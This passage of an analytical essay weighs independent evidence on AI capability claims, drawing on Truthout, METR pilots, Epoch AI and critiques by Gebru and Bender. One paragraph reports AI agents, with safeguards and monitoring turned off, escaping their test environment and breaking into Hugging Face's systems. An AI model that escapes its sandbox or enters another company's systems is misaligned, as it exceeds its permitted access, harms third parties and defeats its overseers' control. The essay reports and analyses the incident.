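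Truthout's article is as critical of the companies as Gebru and Bender are, but it accepts that OpenAI's tools proved the prize problem and turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. A proof in that form answers the worry about plausible but incorrect arguments. It doesn't settle who deserves credit for the ideas, and Truthout reports that two mathematicians had already made meaningful advances on the problem.

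METR's pilot with Fable 5 is also relevant because it tested a model from that summer with people who didn't choose which model they got. Its task had a checkable result, as Gebru and Bender would expect. Epoch AI's ordinary work depends more on judgment, and Hong found that even November's best models didn't do it to the standard expected of an employee.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is a weaker reply. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the assessment's central finding significant but points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic's redactions also mean that someone who already distrusts the company cannot check the finding.

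These tests don't resolve the argument about responsibility. Truthout reports that OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards before the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and had not used routine monitoring that could have prevented it. Those failures help explain why nobody stopped the agents. The agents still had to find a way out of their test environment and into another company's systems, so the incident is evidence of both carelessness and ability.

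Waiting for independent evidence, as Gebru and Bender advise, protects people from exaggerated launch claims, but by the time a careful trial is published, the developer has usually replaced the model it tested. METR published its pilot on 30 November, more than five months after Fable 5 came out, and by then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.
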